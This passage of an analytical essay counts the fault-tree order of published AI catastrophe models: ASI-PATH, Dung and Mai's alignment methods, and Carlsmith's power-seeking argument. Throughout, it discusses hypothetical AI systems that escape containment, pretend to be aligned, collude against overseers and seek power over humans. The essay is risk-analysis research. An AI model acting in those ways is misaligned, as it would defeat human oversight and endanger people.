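Jackson and colleagues suggest using several models that differ in structure or granularity. Agreement between the models raises confidence, and the modellers can learn from any differences which assumptions matter most. Two models might give very different figures for expected damage and still rank the same safeguards as most valuable. By the same reasoning, if better monitoring ranks above more testing in both a four-box tree and a ten-box tree, a company could act on that without settling the cut-set order.

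Agreed vocabularies would also help. In cybersecurity, modellers can draw on MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods, so two teams can count the same steps. Jackson and colleagues find no equivalent for loss of control.

### The same problem in causal modelling

Philosophers call this the problem of variable choice. A causal model represents a situation with variables and equations for how each depends on others. The modeller's choice of variables can affect which causal claims count as true.

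James Woodward's *The Problem of Variable Choice* (2016) starts from the view that some choices of variables are better than others for causal analysis, and judges them by what would happen if someone intervened. An intervention could set a good variable to a definite value with a definite effect. It should also be possible to set each variable whatever the values of the others. Total cholesterol is the standard example of a bad variable. Raising it has no definite effect on heart disease, because the effect depends on which kind of cholesterol goes up.

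"Alignment fails" has the same defect, because different ways of preventing it might have very different effects on the probability of a catastrophe. A company could give the system better aims, or it could watch a system with bad aims more closely. Closer monitoring would not help if someone later stole the weights and ran the system without the monitor.

In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2010), Joseph Halpern and Christopher Hitchcock accept that the choice of variables is partly subjective, but hold that some models are still inappropriate. In particular, separate variables should not stand for logically related events. This would rule out a tree with one box for copying half a file and another for copying all of it.

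### From cut sets to causes

One might hope to choose which events to include in a fault tree by checking which of them are causes. A minimal cut set describes a way a system could fail, whereas an "actual cause" brought about a failure on a particular occasion. In July 2026 Caltais and colleagues worked out how the two are connected. They convert each event in the tree, including the output of every gate, into a variable that someone could set from outside. Then they apply three successive definitions of actual cause (original, updated and modified) from work by Halpern and the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

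If the events of one minimal cut set occur and no other basic events do, each of those events is an actual cause of the top event under all three definitions. A catastrophe of order 4 would then have four causes, and it would not have happened without all four. One person could blame the monitor and another the training, and both could be right. Someone can therefore correctly trace a catastrophe to one failure even when the order is high.

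The result also depends on the tree. Take the lock in Utrecht, which stays shut if the electricity fails or if the public and the operator both fail to act. Suppose the electricity fails and the public misses the fish, but the operator is alert. An analyst can draw the logic in two ways:

- electricity + (public · operator)
- (electricity + public) · (electricity + operator)

The trees have the same minimal cut sets, but under the original definition the public's failure is a cause of the closed lock only in the second tree. Caltais and colleagues regard this as an advantage, because a gate can represent a real event that could have direct causes of its own, including ones the modeller overlooked. Under the modified definition, only the logic matters, and the electricity failure is the sole cause in both trees.

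Even the modified definition takes the list of basic events as given. If "alignment fails" is a single basic event and it causes a catastrophe, there is one cause. If the modeller splits it into four failed safeguards joined by AND, there are four. If the modeller splits it into two flaws joined by OR and both are present, the two flaws together count as one cause, because either flaw would have been enough without the other. Caltais and colleagues write that the choice of variables "crucially affects what qualifies as actual cause". Their theorems connect cut sets to causes within a tree, but can't show that the tree was the right one to draw.

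### Convention or mechanism

Conventionalists hold that order is only ever relative to a vocabulary of events. Their best argument is that one can translate between vocabularies without losing anything. Suppose either of two pumps is enough to keep water flowing. With the basic events "pump 1 fails" and "pump 2 fails", the order is 2. A modeller could instead choose "both pumps fail", "only pump 1 fails" and "only pump 2 fails". Then one event is enough to stop the water, so the order is 1. Every statement in one vocabulary has an equivalent in the other, and the probabilities agree. Conventionalists argue that if two descriptions agree on all the facts, a number that differs between them can't be a fact about the pumps.

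A realist can reply that only some vocabularies follow separable mechanisms. A mechanic can repair pump 1 whatever the state of pump 2, but can't work on "only pump 1 fails" in the same way, because a fault in pump 2 would turn it into "both pumps fail". The events "only pump 1 fails", "only pump 2 fails" and "both pumps fail" also exclude one another, so they fail Woodward's condition that one can set each variable whatever the values of the others. Sometimes the joint failure should be a basic event. If both pumps run off one power line, a break in the line stops both, and the order is 1 because of the plant's wiring, which anyone can inspect and which doesn't depend on the choice of vocabulary.

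The realist seems to be right about the pumps, but the argument doesn't produce a unique cut-set order. Mechanics can also replace a motor's insulation and its surge protector separately, so separable mechanisms exist at several levels of detail, and a modeller still needs a purpose or a source of data to choose a level. The realist can defend a narrower claim, such as "no single fault in the power supply stops both pumps", which is true or false however anyone draws the fault tree.

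To make a similar claim about alignment, a realist would need evidence that the safeguards are separable. Developers could look for it by changing the training and measuring whether the monitor then misses more of the harmful actions the system attempts, or by checking whether the same systems pass the tests and get past the monitor. Without such results for a particular system, an order of 4 shows that its developers planned four safeguards, but not whether four separate things would have to go wrong. For now, the conventionalist has the stronger argument about alignment.

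## Published AI catastrophe models counted at several levels of detail

The ASI-PATH model develops one AI catastrophe through several layers of a fault tree, so a reader can count the order at any layer. Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, built it from the literature on artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. In their scenario, people create a "seed AI" that improves itself repeatedly. This "takeoff" produces an ASI with a "decisive strategic advantage", meaning enough power to dominate the world, which it uses to cause a global catastrophe. The model contains only events and gates, with no probabilities, because Barrett and Baum consider most of the parameters too uncertain.

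### From one event to six

| Where the reader stops | Events that must all occur | Order |
|---|---|---|
| Top event | An ASI causes a catastrophe | 1 |
| Second layer | The ASI gains a decisive advantage; its actions are unsafe | 2 |
| Third layer | A takeoff to superintelligence is possible; people create a seed AI; containment fails; human attempts to make its goals safe fail; the AI does not make its own goals safe; nothing deters it | 6 |

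In *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017) confirm that every gate in these layers is an AND gate and calculate the probability of catastrophe as the product of six probabilities. They use the model to compare the views of Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, two writers on superintelligence who disagree about containment and about both ways of making goals safe. The other three events are irrelevant to that disagreement, so Baum and colleagues set their probabilities to 1 for convenience. An event certain to occur can be dropped from a cut set, so the tree has order 3 in their analysis.

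Barrett and Baum, who also built ASI-PATH, count fewer events in their 2017 paper, *Risk Analysis and Risk Management for the Artificial Superintelligence Research and Development Process*. In that model, a catastrophe occurs if an ASI is physically possible, someone builds one, it gains a decisive advantage and its actions are unsafe. These events form a cut set of order 4. Barrett and Baum then split "unsafe actions" into unsafe goals and a lack of deterrence, which raises the order to 5. ASI-PATH has one more event because it splits unsafe goals into a human failure and a failure of the AI to correct itself. The 2017 tree also allows people to build an ASI directly, without a seed AI, but this alternative is under an OR gate, so it doesn't affect the order.

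Some of the six events overlap if their names are taken literally. An ASI can't break out of containment unless someone has created a seed AI and a takeoff was possible, so the third event would imply the first two. Barrett and Baum also write that if containment fails, the ASI gains a decisive advantage. The six events are separate only if "containment fails" means "the safeguards would not hold such an AI", which could be true even if nobody ever built one. The counts below use this reading.

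### Seed AI and containment

The event "people create a seed AI" can be divided into seven alternatives. Six are single events, such as an AI that specializes in improving itself or an AI partly modelled on the brain. The seventh is whole brain emulation, a complete digital copy of a human brain, which requires three events: scanning a brain, translating the scan into a digital representation and running the simulation. If the other third-layer events stay undivided, the model has six minimal cut sets of order 6 and one of order 8.

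The order of the model is still 6, but an analyst who kept only the smallest cut sets would drop whole brain emulation. Cut-set size is a poor reason to ignore it. Barrett and Baum suggest that emulation may need less of an intellectual breakthrough than the other designs. It ranks last because they listed its steps, whereas they drew "other AGI" (artificial general intelligence, here a seed AI at about human level or above) as a single box, however many steps it would take to build.

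The cut-set order for containment depends on whether two failures are joined by "or" or "and". Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if takeoff limits fail *or* if superintelligence containment fails. They then restate this as a seed AI taking off *and* the resulting ASI not being contained. They kept both sentences in the version dated February 2017.

Takeoff limits can fail in six ways, since a fast or a slow takeoff can each come from more hardware, better hardware or better software. Superintelligence containment can fail in two ways: the developers use none, or the ASI escapes. The two readings therefore give:

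| Gate | Minimal cut sets for "containment fails" | Order of the whole model |
|---|---|---|
| OR | 8 of order 1 | 6 |
| AND | 12 of order 2 | 7 |

The AND reading better fits their definition of containment, which is any measure that keeps an AI from gaining a decisive advantage. Suppose an AI becomes superintelligent despite the limits on takeoff but remains shut inside an isolated computer. Containment has worked because the AI has no decisive advantage, yet with an OR gate this would be a failure. Using AND instead of OR adds only one event to a cut set, but it can greatly reduce the probability of failure. If each of the two kinds of safeguard fails independently 1 time in 10, containment fails 19% of the time with OR and 1% with AND.

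In addition to the fault tree, Barrett and Baum's ASI-PATH model includes possible interventions, with arrows to the events they could influence. One is a review board that assesses risky projects, which could stop a project from creating a seed AI and could require projects to use containment. Without effective review boards, failures would therefore be more likely in two branches at once. Cut-set order does not reflect this connection, because the board is not a basic event and so appears in no cut set.

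### The gates marked "AND/OR?"

Barrett and Baum found that human attempts to make an ASI's goals safe were the hardest part to model, because researchers disagreed about what safe goals would require. One of their diagrams lists four kinds of measure that developers could build into the seed AI: safe goals, stable goals that survive self-improvement, openness to training during takeoff, and anything else. A lower gate combines the failures of these four, and an upper gate combines the failure of the built-in measures with the failure of measures taken during takeoff. They label both gates "AND/OR?" because either AND or OR could be right.

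The labels record uncertainty about the model's structure, much as a probability distribution records uncertainty about a number. With AND, any one measure is enough for safety, while with OR, all of them are needed. The table treats measures during takeoff as one event and leaves the other five third-layer events undivided. The last column illustrates the case where each of the five measures fails independently 1 time in 10.

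| Upper gate | Lower gate | What safe goals require | Order of the branch | Order of the model | Probability that goals are unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | AND | Any one of the five measures | 5 | 10 | 0.001% |
| AND | OR | Measures during takeoff, or all four built-in measures | 2 | 7 | 3.4% |
| OR | AND | Measures during takeoff and at least one built-in measure | 1 | 6 | 10% |
| OR | OR | All five measures | 1 | 6 | 41% |

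With the AND reading of containment, the orders for the whole model would be 11, 8, 7 and 7.

The basic events and their probabilities are the same in every row, but the result varies by a factor of about 41,000. The bottom two rows have the same cut-set order, even though one has four times the risk of the other.

Barrett and Baum suggest giving each combination of gates a probability. If all four are equally likely, the chance of unsafe goals in this example is 13.6%, and three quarters of that comes from the bottom row. The top row, which has the highest order, contributes almost nothing. Someone who is unsure which row is correct should therefore worry mostly about the rows of low order. The average of the four orders is 2.25, but no row has that order.

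There may also be a fifth possibility. To illustrate the OR gate, Barrett and Baum point out that safe goals may be useless if they aren't stable. To illustrate the AND gate, they suggest that an AI open to training may not need safe or stable goals beforehand, because its trainers can adjust them. Both could be true. Goals would then be safe if they were safe and stable from the start, or if the AI was open to training and people trained it well during takeoff. Leaving aside the catch-all category, goal safety fails if

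(unsafe + unstable) · (not open to training + poor training).

This has four minimal cut sets of order 2, which makes the order of the whole model 7. No setting of the two uncertain gates produces it.

A shared event could also lower the order. Barrett and Baum note that people can train an AI during takeoff only if the takeoff is slow. A fast takeoff is also one way takeoff limits fail. Suppose a modeller puts fast takeoff under both branches and uses the OR reading of containment. If both uncertain gates are AND, the order falls from 10 to 9. If the upper gate is OR, it falls from 6 to 5, because a fast takeoff now defeats both containment and the human attempts to make goals safe.

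Barrett and Baum also divide the same branch by what researchers might attempt. They distinguish attempts that rely on mathematical proof before launch, attempts that steer the AI during takeoff without such proof, and all others. Each kind can fail for five reasons (no attempt, a flawed theory, faulty implementation, an adversary, or something else), either before or during takeoff, which gives ten ways for each kind to fail and thirty in all.

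An AND gate makes sense above the three kinds of attempt, because an OR gate would make goals unsafe whenever nobody attempted a mathematical proof, even if another method had worked. With AND, the branch has order 3 and 1,000 minimal cut sets, and the model has order 8. With OR, the branch would have order 1 and 30 minimal cut sets, and the model would have order 6. But the thirty events may not all be separate. If researchers are wrong about which goals are safe, they could prove that the AI has a goal they wrongly think is safe, or train it towards that goal. If the model included this mistake as a single event, that event would defeat both approaches.

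### Seven alignment methods or two failure modes

Dung and Mai did not draw a fault tree, but their comparison of alignment methods is easy to turn into one. The seven methods are:

- **Human feedback:** people rate a system's outputs, and training favours those with high ratings.
- **AI feedback:** another AI does the rating, guided by written principles.
- **Weak-to-strong generalization:** a less capable supervisor trains a more capable system.
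- **Debate:** two systems argue opposite sides before a human judge.
- **Representation engineering:** researchers find and alter the internal patterns that correspond to concepts such as honesty.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains and predicts but has no goals of its own to pursue.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person divides hard tasks among weaker AIs, then trains a stronger AI on the combined results.

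Dung and Mai check each method against seven conditions that might make it fail. In the table below, "cost" means developers are unwilling or unable to make the sacrifices safety requires, such as accepting a less capable system. "Capability" means AI becomes extremely capable or improves in sudden jumps. "Deception" means systems start pretending to be aligned early in development, and "collusion" means they work together against their overseers. "Emergent" stands for emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, leads to bad behaviour in many other areas. "Evaluation" means judging work is not much easier than doing it. "Generalization" means systems apply what they learned in alignment training to new situations in dangerous ways.

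| Method | Cost | Capability | Deception | Collusion | Emergent | Evaluation | Generalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Debate | ? | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
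| Scientist AI | yes | ? | no | ? | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

Suppose that alignment fails only if all seven methods fail. With each method's failure as a basic event, the tree is a single AND gate, and its only minimal cut set has order 7. If a method instead fails whenever any of its "yes" conditions holds, each method's failure becomes an OR gate over those conditions, and the methods share many of them. Dangerous generalization defeats every method except Scientist AI, which fails if developers won't pay for it. These two conditions together defeat all seven methods and no single condition does, so the smallest cut set has order 2.

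The same recount works for smaller combinations of methods:

| Methods used together | Order in methods | Order in failure conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong | 3 | 1 |
| Debate, representation engineering | 2 | 1 |
| Representation engineering, Scientist AI | 2 | 2 |
| All seven | 7 | 2 |

Any one of five conditions would defeat all three methods in the top row. Dung and Mai explain that these methods share most of their weaknesses because they all depend on the usual way of training large models. They see more promise in combining debate with representation engineering, since the only weakness the two clearly share is dangerous generalization. The lowest cut-set order is 1 for both this pair and the top row, but the pair has only one minimal cut set of that order, compared with five for the top row.

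The result of 2 for all seven methods doesn't depend on the question marks. Counting them as "no" gives one minimal cut set of order 2 and four of order 3, while counting them as "yes" gives four of order 2. Dung and Mai's discussion differs from their table in places. They describe extreme capability as a failure mode of Scientist AI, where the table has a question mark, and they say that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, where the table has "no". Changing the table to match the discussion leaves the order at 2. Dangerous generalization and unwillingness to pay still form a minimal cut set, and so do extreme capability and early deception.

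A more serious problem is that Dung and Mai define a failure mode as a condition that gives a method a "non-negligible chance" of failing. Conditions that only make failure possible don't form a cut set. If each of the seven methods also needs a separate piece of bad luck to fail, all seven pieces must occur along with the two conditions, and the order becomes 9. Suppose both conditions hold and each method then fails half the time. All seven fail together 1 time in 128 if their failures are independent, but half the time if they always coincide. The table doesn't show which case is closer to the truth, because it lists which methods are vulnerable to each condition but not whether they would fail on the same occasions.

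"Dangerous generalization" may also be too broad to count as one event. For human feedback, Dung and Mai's example is a system that learns to be honest only in situations like those in training. For representation engineering, they worry that training will teach a system to deceive more effectively. If dangerous generalization is a different event for each method, it no longer defeats six of them at once. The order then rises to 3 if the question marks count as "no". All eight cut sets of that size include unwillingness to pay, and one combines it with early deception and extreme capability.

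Unwillingness to pay is an odd member of the cut set, because a company that won't pay for Scientist AI never has that safeguard, so the safeguard can't fail. It would probably be left with the cheaper methods, all of which are vulnerable to dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai also leave out safety evaluations, monitoring and governance, so even a sound count from their table would give the order of an alignment failure, not of an AI catastrophe. They call the analysis exploratory and their list of failure modes incomplete. The order of 2 is best taken as a reason to doubt that the seven methods are separate protections.

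### An analysis that cannot be counted

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, October 2026) describes six failures that could lead from a misaligned AI to an existential catastrophe: failures of technical alignment, evaluation, containment, governance, intervention, and preservation or recovery. These need not form a cut set of order 6, because the paper presents the sequence as an illustration "rather than establishing necessary stages". Evaluation may succeed, for example, but governance may still fail to act on the results. Misuse may involve no alignment failure, because the person misusing an AI may need it to follow instructions perfectly.

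In their more formal model, Sienicki and Sienicki combine evaluation, containment, governance and intervention into one variable, the weakness of safeguards. Treating the remaining stages as an AND gate would therefore give an order of 3 instead of 6. Neither number would be justified, because the model has no gates or definite list of basic events from which to derive cut sets. It makes the risk of each pathway an unspecified function of variables such as capability, autonomy and access, which are matters of degree, whereas basic events either occur or don't. Sienicki and Sienicki also reject multiplying all the variables together, since the product would be zero whenever one of them was zero, even on pathways that don't require it.

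They do give one exact formula. If C is a civilization-scale catastrophe caused by AI and E is a permanent existential outcome, then

P(E) = P(C) × P(E given C) + P(E without C).

The last term covers outcomes such as a gradual and permanent loss of human control. One could draw the formula as an OR gate with two alternatives: a catastrophe that humanity fails to recover from, which has order 2, and an existential outcome without a catastrophe, which has order 1. The tree would have order 1, but only because it doesn't break gradual loss of control into smaller events.

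### Changes of detail and changes of substance

Two trees differ in substance, not just in detail, if there is a situation in which the top event occurs in one but not the other. Dividing whole brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation changes only the detail, because a completed emulation is just the result of those three steps. The two readings of containment differ in substance, because they give different results for the superintelligent AI in the isolated computer. Changing the settings of the "AND/OR?" gates is also a change of substance. If an AI has safe but unstable goals, and every other measure works, its goals count as safe when both gates are AND and as unsafe when both are OR.

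Counting two failure conditions instead of seven alignment methods is also a substantive change, because it assumes that one condition can defeat several methods together. Researchers could test this by applying the methods to the same model and checking whether they fail in the same situations. If the methods mostly fail in different situations, counting the seven separately would be better.

Most of ASI-PATH's increase from order 2 to order 6 comes from added detail, but part of it depends on an assumption. The AND gate above the unsafe actions implies that an AI stays safe once people have given it safe goals. But Baum and colleagues mention Goertzel's suggestion that superintelligent minds may all converge on the same values, in which case an AI that started with desirable values could drift towards undesirable ones. A modeller who takes this seriously would add "the AI's values drift"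 as an alternative to the two failures that make goals unsafe. The order of the third layer would then be 5, because drift could lead to catastrophe even if people had succeeded in making the AI's goals safe.

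## Carlsmith's six-premise argument with its premises merged and split

Barrett and Baum left probabilities out of ASI-PATH, so a reader who counts its events differently can't see how that affects the estimated risk. Readers can make that comparison with *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), by Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organization Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith divides one route to catastrophe into six premises and gives each a probability conditional on the earlier ones.

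The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any aim. If people build capable AI systems whose aims differ from what the developers intended, those systems have a reason to seek power over humans, and they might end up keeping it. The argument concerns "advanced AI", which here means systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as scientific research, hacking or persuasion, and that make and carry out plans based on models of the world. Those models must be good enough to show what gaining power would achieve.

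| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the earlier premises | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build advanced AI | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 0.80 | 0.52 |
| 3. Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that will, but that still look attractive to deploy | 0.40 | 0.208 |
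| 4. Some deployed systems do seek power in unintended ways, causing more than $1 trillion of damage in total | 0.65 | 0.135 |
| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 0.40 | 0.054 |
| 6. The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to civilization | 0.95 | 0.051 |

Multiplying Carlsmith's estimates for the six premises gives about 5%. He describes this figure as highly unstable. When he entered low and high estimates, the product ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

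In a March 2022 talk, published as *Video and Transcript of Presentation on Existential Risk from Power-Seeking AI*, Carlsmith raised his total estimate to above 10% and said that he had become more worried about premises 2 to 5 in particular. He gave no new figures for them, but raising each of the four probabilities by about a fifth, to 0.95, 0.48, 0.77 and 0.48, would double the product to 10% and leave the cut-set order at 6.

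Carlsmith's most recent estimate dates from November 2025, when he left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith (2025) puts the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. This estimate has no 2070 deadline and no breakdown by premise, so it can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

### The same argument at orders from 1 to 7

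As a fault tree, the argument is one AND gate over six basic events. It has a single minimal cut set, of order 6.

Even this count depends on how one reads the premises. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, restates them as unconditional claims, which suits a paper that challenges particular premises. Read that way, the premises overlap, as some of the ASI-PATH events do. Premise 5 implies premises 1 and 4, and premise 6 would be enough by itself. To keep six separate events, one has to read premise 5 as "damage on that scale would grow into disempowerment", which could be true even if the damage never happened.

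Premises 1 and 2 merge into "advanced AI is feasible and people have strong reasons to build it", with a probability of 0.65 × 0.80 = 0.52. Premises 3 to 5 merge into "alignment fails", with a probability of 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 = 0.104. With premise 6, that makes three events. "Alignment fails" is a loose name for the second event, because premise 5 also depends on how governments and companies respond once the damage is visible.

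Carlsmith's discussion of premise 3 supports two ways of splitting it. He separates the absolute difficulty of building a safe system from its difficulty relative to building a dangerous one that looks attractive. If safe systems were easy to build, they couldn't be much harder to build than dangerous ones, so both parts are necessary and an AND gate joins them. He gives no probabilities for the parts, so suppose they are 0.5 for the absolute difficulty and 0.8 for the relative difficulty given the absolute difficulty.

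He also describes different reasons why a dangerous system might look attractive. It might pretend to be aligned, or it might be so useful that its owners overestimate their control over it or knowingly take the risk because competitors are doing so. Either deception or usefulness is enough on its own, so this split uses an OR gate. If the two are independent and have probabilities of 0.25 and 0.20, at least one holds with a probability of 1 − 0.75 × 0.80 = 0.40.

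| How the modeller draws the argument | Calculation | Minimal cut sets | Order | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything merged | 0.051 | 1 | 1 | 5.1% |
| Premises 1 and 2 merged; 3 to 5 merged | 0.52 × 0.104 × 0.95 | 1 | 3 | 5.1% |
| Six premises | 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 1 | 6 | 5.1% |
| Premise 3 split by OR | 0.52 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.80) × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 2 | 6 | 5.1% |
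| Premise 3 split by AND | 0.52 × (0.5 × 0.8) × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 | 1 | 7 | 5.1% |

A stricter tree would put the OR gate under the relative difficulty only, since safe systems must be hard to build in either case. This tree has two cut sets of order 7.

The invented figures for the parts combine to give the old 0.40. If each part were instead given 0.40, the result would be 2.1% with the AND gate and 8.2% with the OR gate. The OR row also assumes that the later premises are equally likely whichever alternative holds, which is doubtful. A system that hid its aims before deployment may keep hiding them until it is too late to correct the system, so disempowerment may be more likely by that route. The 0.40 for premise 5 would then be an average over the two routes.

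Carlsmith published his own three-premise version to check the effects of framing. It keeps premise 1 at 0.65, gives premise 3 a probability of 0.35, and gives 0.20 to a final premise that deployed systems disempower humans on a catastrophic scale. The product is 4.6%. This version also has order 3, but it drops the premise about incentives instead of merging it with another. Premise 3 falls from 0.40 to 0.35 because it no longer assumes strong incentives to build these systems, and fewer dangerous systems would look attractive without them. The 0.35 fits the longer argument if premise 3 has a 15% chance of being true without strong incentives, since 0.80 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.15 = 0.35.

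However, the total of 4.6% is slightly inconsistent with 5.1%, because removing a condition from an argument can't lower its probability. The difference is trivial compared with a range of 1% to 40%, but it shows that estimating a merged event afresh can give a different answer from multiplying the probabilities of its parts.

Other writers have divided similar arguments differently. *Loss of control*, by the careers-advice organization 80,000 Hours, uses five claims. One claim, that humans will probably build advanced AI with long-term goals, roughly covers premises 1 and 2, and another combines disempowerment with catastrophe. The fifth claim, that the problem is neglected, is a reason to work on the problem but not an event that a catastrophe requires, so a tree based on the five claims would have an order of 4 at most.

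All these trees cover only one route to catastrophe. Carlsmith points out that someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without strong incentives, or that a less advanced system might seek power. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. The obvious way to include them is to put an OR gate at the top of the tree, joining the six-premise route to a basic event called "some other route". The new event is a minimal cut set by itself, so the order of the model drops from 6 to 1, while the probability rises only to 6% or 7%. If the modeller instead put curiosity beside incentives under a lower OR gate, the order would stay at 6.

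### Why the premises are so likely

An analyst who ranked cut sets by order would put a six-event set near the bottom of the list or never compute it. Six independent events, each with a probability of 0.1, would all occur one time in a million. Carlsmith's six premises have a joint probability about 51,000 times as high. Their geometric mean is 0.61, so a typical premise removes about two fifths of the remaining probability, compared with nine tenths for an event at 0.1. The six premises together reduce the probability about as much as 1.3 independent events at 0.1 would.

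The premises have high probabilities partly because each is conditional on the ones before it. The chance of $1 trillion of damage by this route is 13.5% at the start, but 65% if premises 1 to 3 are true. Under those premises, people have strong reasons to build advanced AI, and dangerous versions are easier to build than safe ones but still tempting to use. Carlsmith expects the less careful developers to use them and the others to feel pressure to follow. The 35% chance that the damage doesn't happen comes mostly from earlier, smaller accidents that prompt a response, limits on what the systems can do, and companies' strong interest in avoiding mistakes on this scale.

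### Failures and background conditions

Some of the premises, such as the one that it becomes possible to build advanced AI, are also likely because they don't describe anything going wrong. An investigator of a warehouse fire wouldn't normally count the oxygen in the air as a failure, although the fire needed it. Fault trees have a standard house-shaped symbol for an event that is expected in normal operation and isn't a fault.

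If we take feasibility and incentives as given, four premises remain, so the order is 4 and the conditional probability is 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 10%. Two people could therefore agree about everything, including the 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070, even if one says that six things must happen and the other says that four things must go wrong.

One could go further and set aside premises 3 and 6. Premise 3 is about how hard a technical problem is, and it could be true before anyone had tried to solve it. Premise 6 is a judgement about an outcome. Only premises 4 and 5 clearly describe failures. In premise 4, people deploy dangerous systems that do enormous damage, and in premise 5, nobody stops the damage from growing. If the other four premises are taken as given, the order is 2 and the probability is 26%.

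What counts as background depends on who is using the model. In Carlsmith's example of what he means by "incentives", if people will buy tables, and the only tables anyone can make are flammable, then there are incentives to make flammable tables, even if buyers would prefer safe ones. A furniture company may have to treat those incentives as background, but a legislature could ban flammable tables.

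The same is true of feasibility. Carlsmith now supports "capability restraint", which means limiting the development of the most advanced AI, ideally through global and enforceable agreements, until people understand much better how to make it safe. Making any one of the six premises false blocks this route, so a model that takes premises 1 and 2 as given leaves out two of the six ways to block it. That may be reasonable in a model for an engineer at an AI company, but a model for governments should keep both.

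### How the order falls as premises come true

When a premise comes true, it drops out of the cut set. The table uses the 2021 probabilities throughout.

| Premises already true | Remaining order | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 5.1% |
| 1 | 5 | 7.9% |
| 1 and 2 | 4 | 9.9% |
| 1 to 3 | 3 | 24.7% |
| 1 to 4 | 2 | 38% |
| 1 to 5 | 1 | 95% |

By late 2026, the evidence on premises 1 and 2 has changed the most. In 2021 Carlsmith thought that existing AI systems lacked agentic planning, strategic awareness or both. Companies now sell AI agents that plan and carry out long tasks. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January that humanity is about to receive "almost unimaginable power". This forecast comes from someone who sells the technology, but it shows what a leading developer thinks it is building.

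The evidence for premise 2 is stronger, and much of it comes from critics. In November 2026 the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) announced a joint statement complaining that Anthropic warns of self-improving AI escaping human control "yet races to build it first". A day later the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, writing as So8res (2026), complained in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* that company leaders across the industry regularly admit a sizable chance that superintelligent machines would destroy humanity. He wrote that they justify building them by saying they can't stop the race but can run it more safely than their competitors. Even if one disagrees with these critics about what the companies ought to do, it would be hard to explain why developers who expect such dangers keep building if the incentives were weak.

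Premise 3 is unsettled. Carlsmith wrote in 2025 that no developer had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that working through the most promising plan in detail had made him more pessimistic. Thorstad is less worried, arguing that language models understand moral reasons well enough not to follow badly specified goals to the letter. When OpenAI's GPT-4o was asked to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, it refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what a far more capable system would do with real power. The lack of an adequate plan doesn't establish premise 3 either, because the premise compares two difficulties and a plan could still appear.

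Premise 4 is far from being met. Its threshold is $1 trillion in damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, and no AI system has caused nearly that much by seeking power.

The remaining order therefore seems to be about 4, and the old probabilities would then give about 10%. But how a premise comes true is also evidence about the later ones. When Carlsmith gave premise 3 a probability of 0.40, he noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on alignment. If advanced AI arrives in the 2020s, researchers will have had much less time before it arrives, which is a reason to raise that figure. However, he set the bar for advanced AI low enough to include some systems too weak to threaten humanity. If only those systems exist so far, premise 1 is true but premises 4 and 5 are less likely for the time being.

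The order can also change when the probability of catastrophe barely does. Raising the probability of premise 1 from 0.65 to 0.95 raises the probability of catastrophe from 5.1% to 7.5%, but the order stays at 6. The order falls to 5 only when premise 1 becomes certain, which adds just 0.4 percentage points more.

### Which premises make good basic events

The table applies the five reasons for stopping at a particular event to each premise. It combines independence with the absence of shared causes, because each premise does equally well on both.

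| Premise | Data | Independent, with no shared cause | Separate changes | Decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Feasibility | partly | no | yes | yes |
| 2. Incentives | partly | no | no | yes |
| 3. Safe systems much harder to build | no | no | no | yes |
| 4. $1 trillion of damage | partly | no | yes | yes |
| 5. Disempowerment | no | no | partly | yes |
| 6. Catastrophe | no | mostly | no | no |

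No premise passes every test, but premises 1 and 4 do best. For premise 1, researchers can measure what AI systems can do, and a government could restrict the supply of computer chips without changing how hard it is to align a given system. For premise 4, economists can estimate damage, and regulators could keep AI systems away from banks or power grids without retraining them. However, premise 4's $1 trillion threshold is a convention, like the margin used to decide when a pump has failed a test. Raising it to $10 trillion would make premise 4 less likely and premise 5 more likely, without changing the product of their probabilities.

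Premise 2 fails the test of separate changes because the competition that gives companies a reason to build advanced AI also pushes them to deploy it early and skimp on safety. A law that weakened the incentives would also change the probabilities of premises 3, 4 and 5. Premise 5 partly passes because governments could prepare to shut down dangerous systems in an emergency, but better alignment would also give them trustworthy AI to help with the response.

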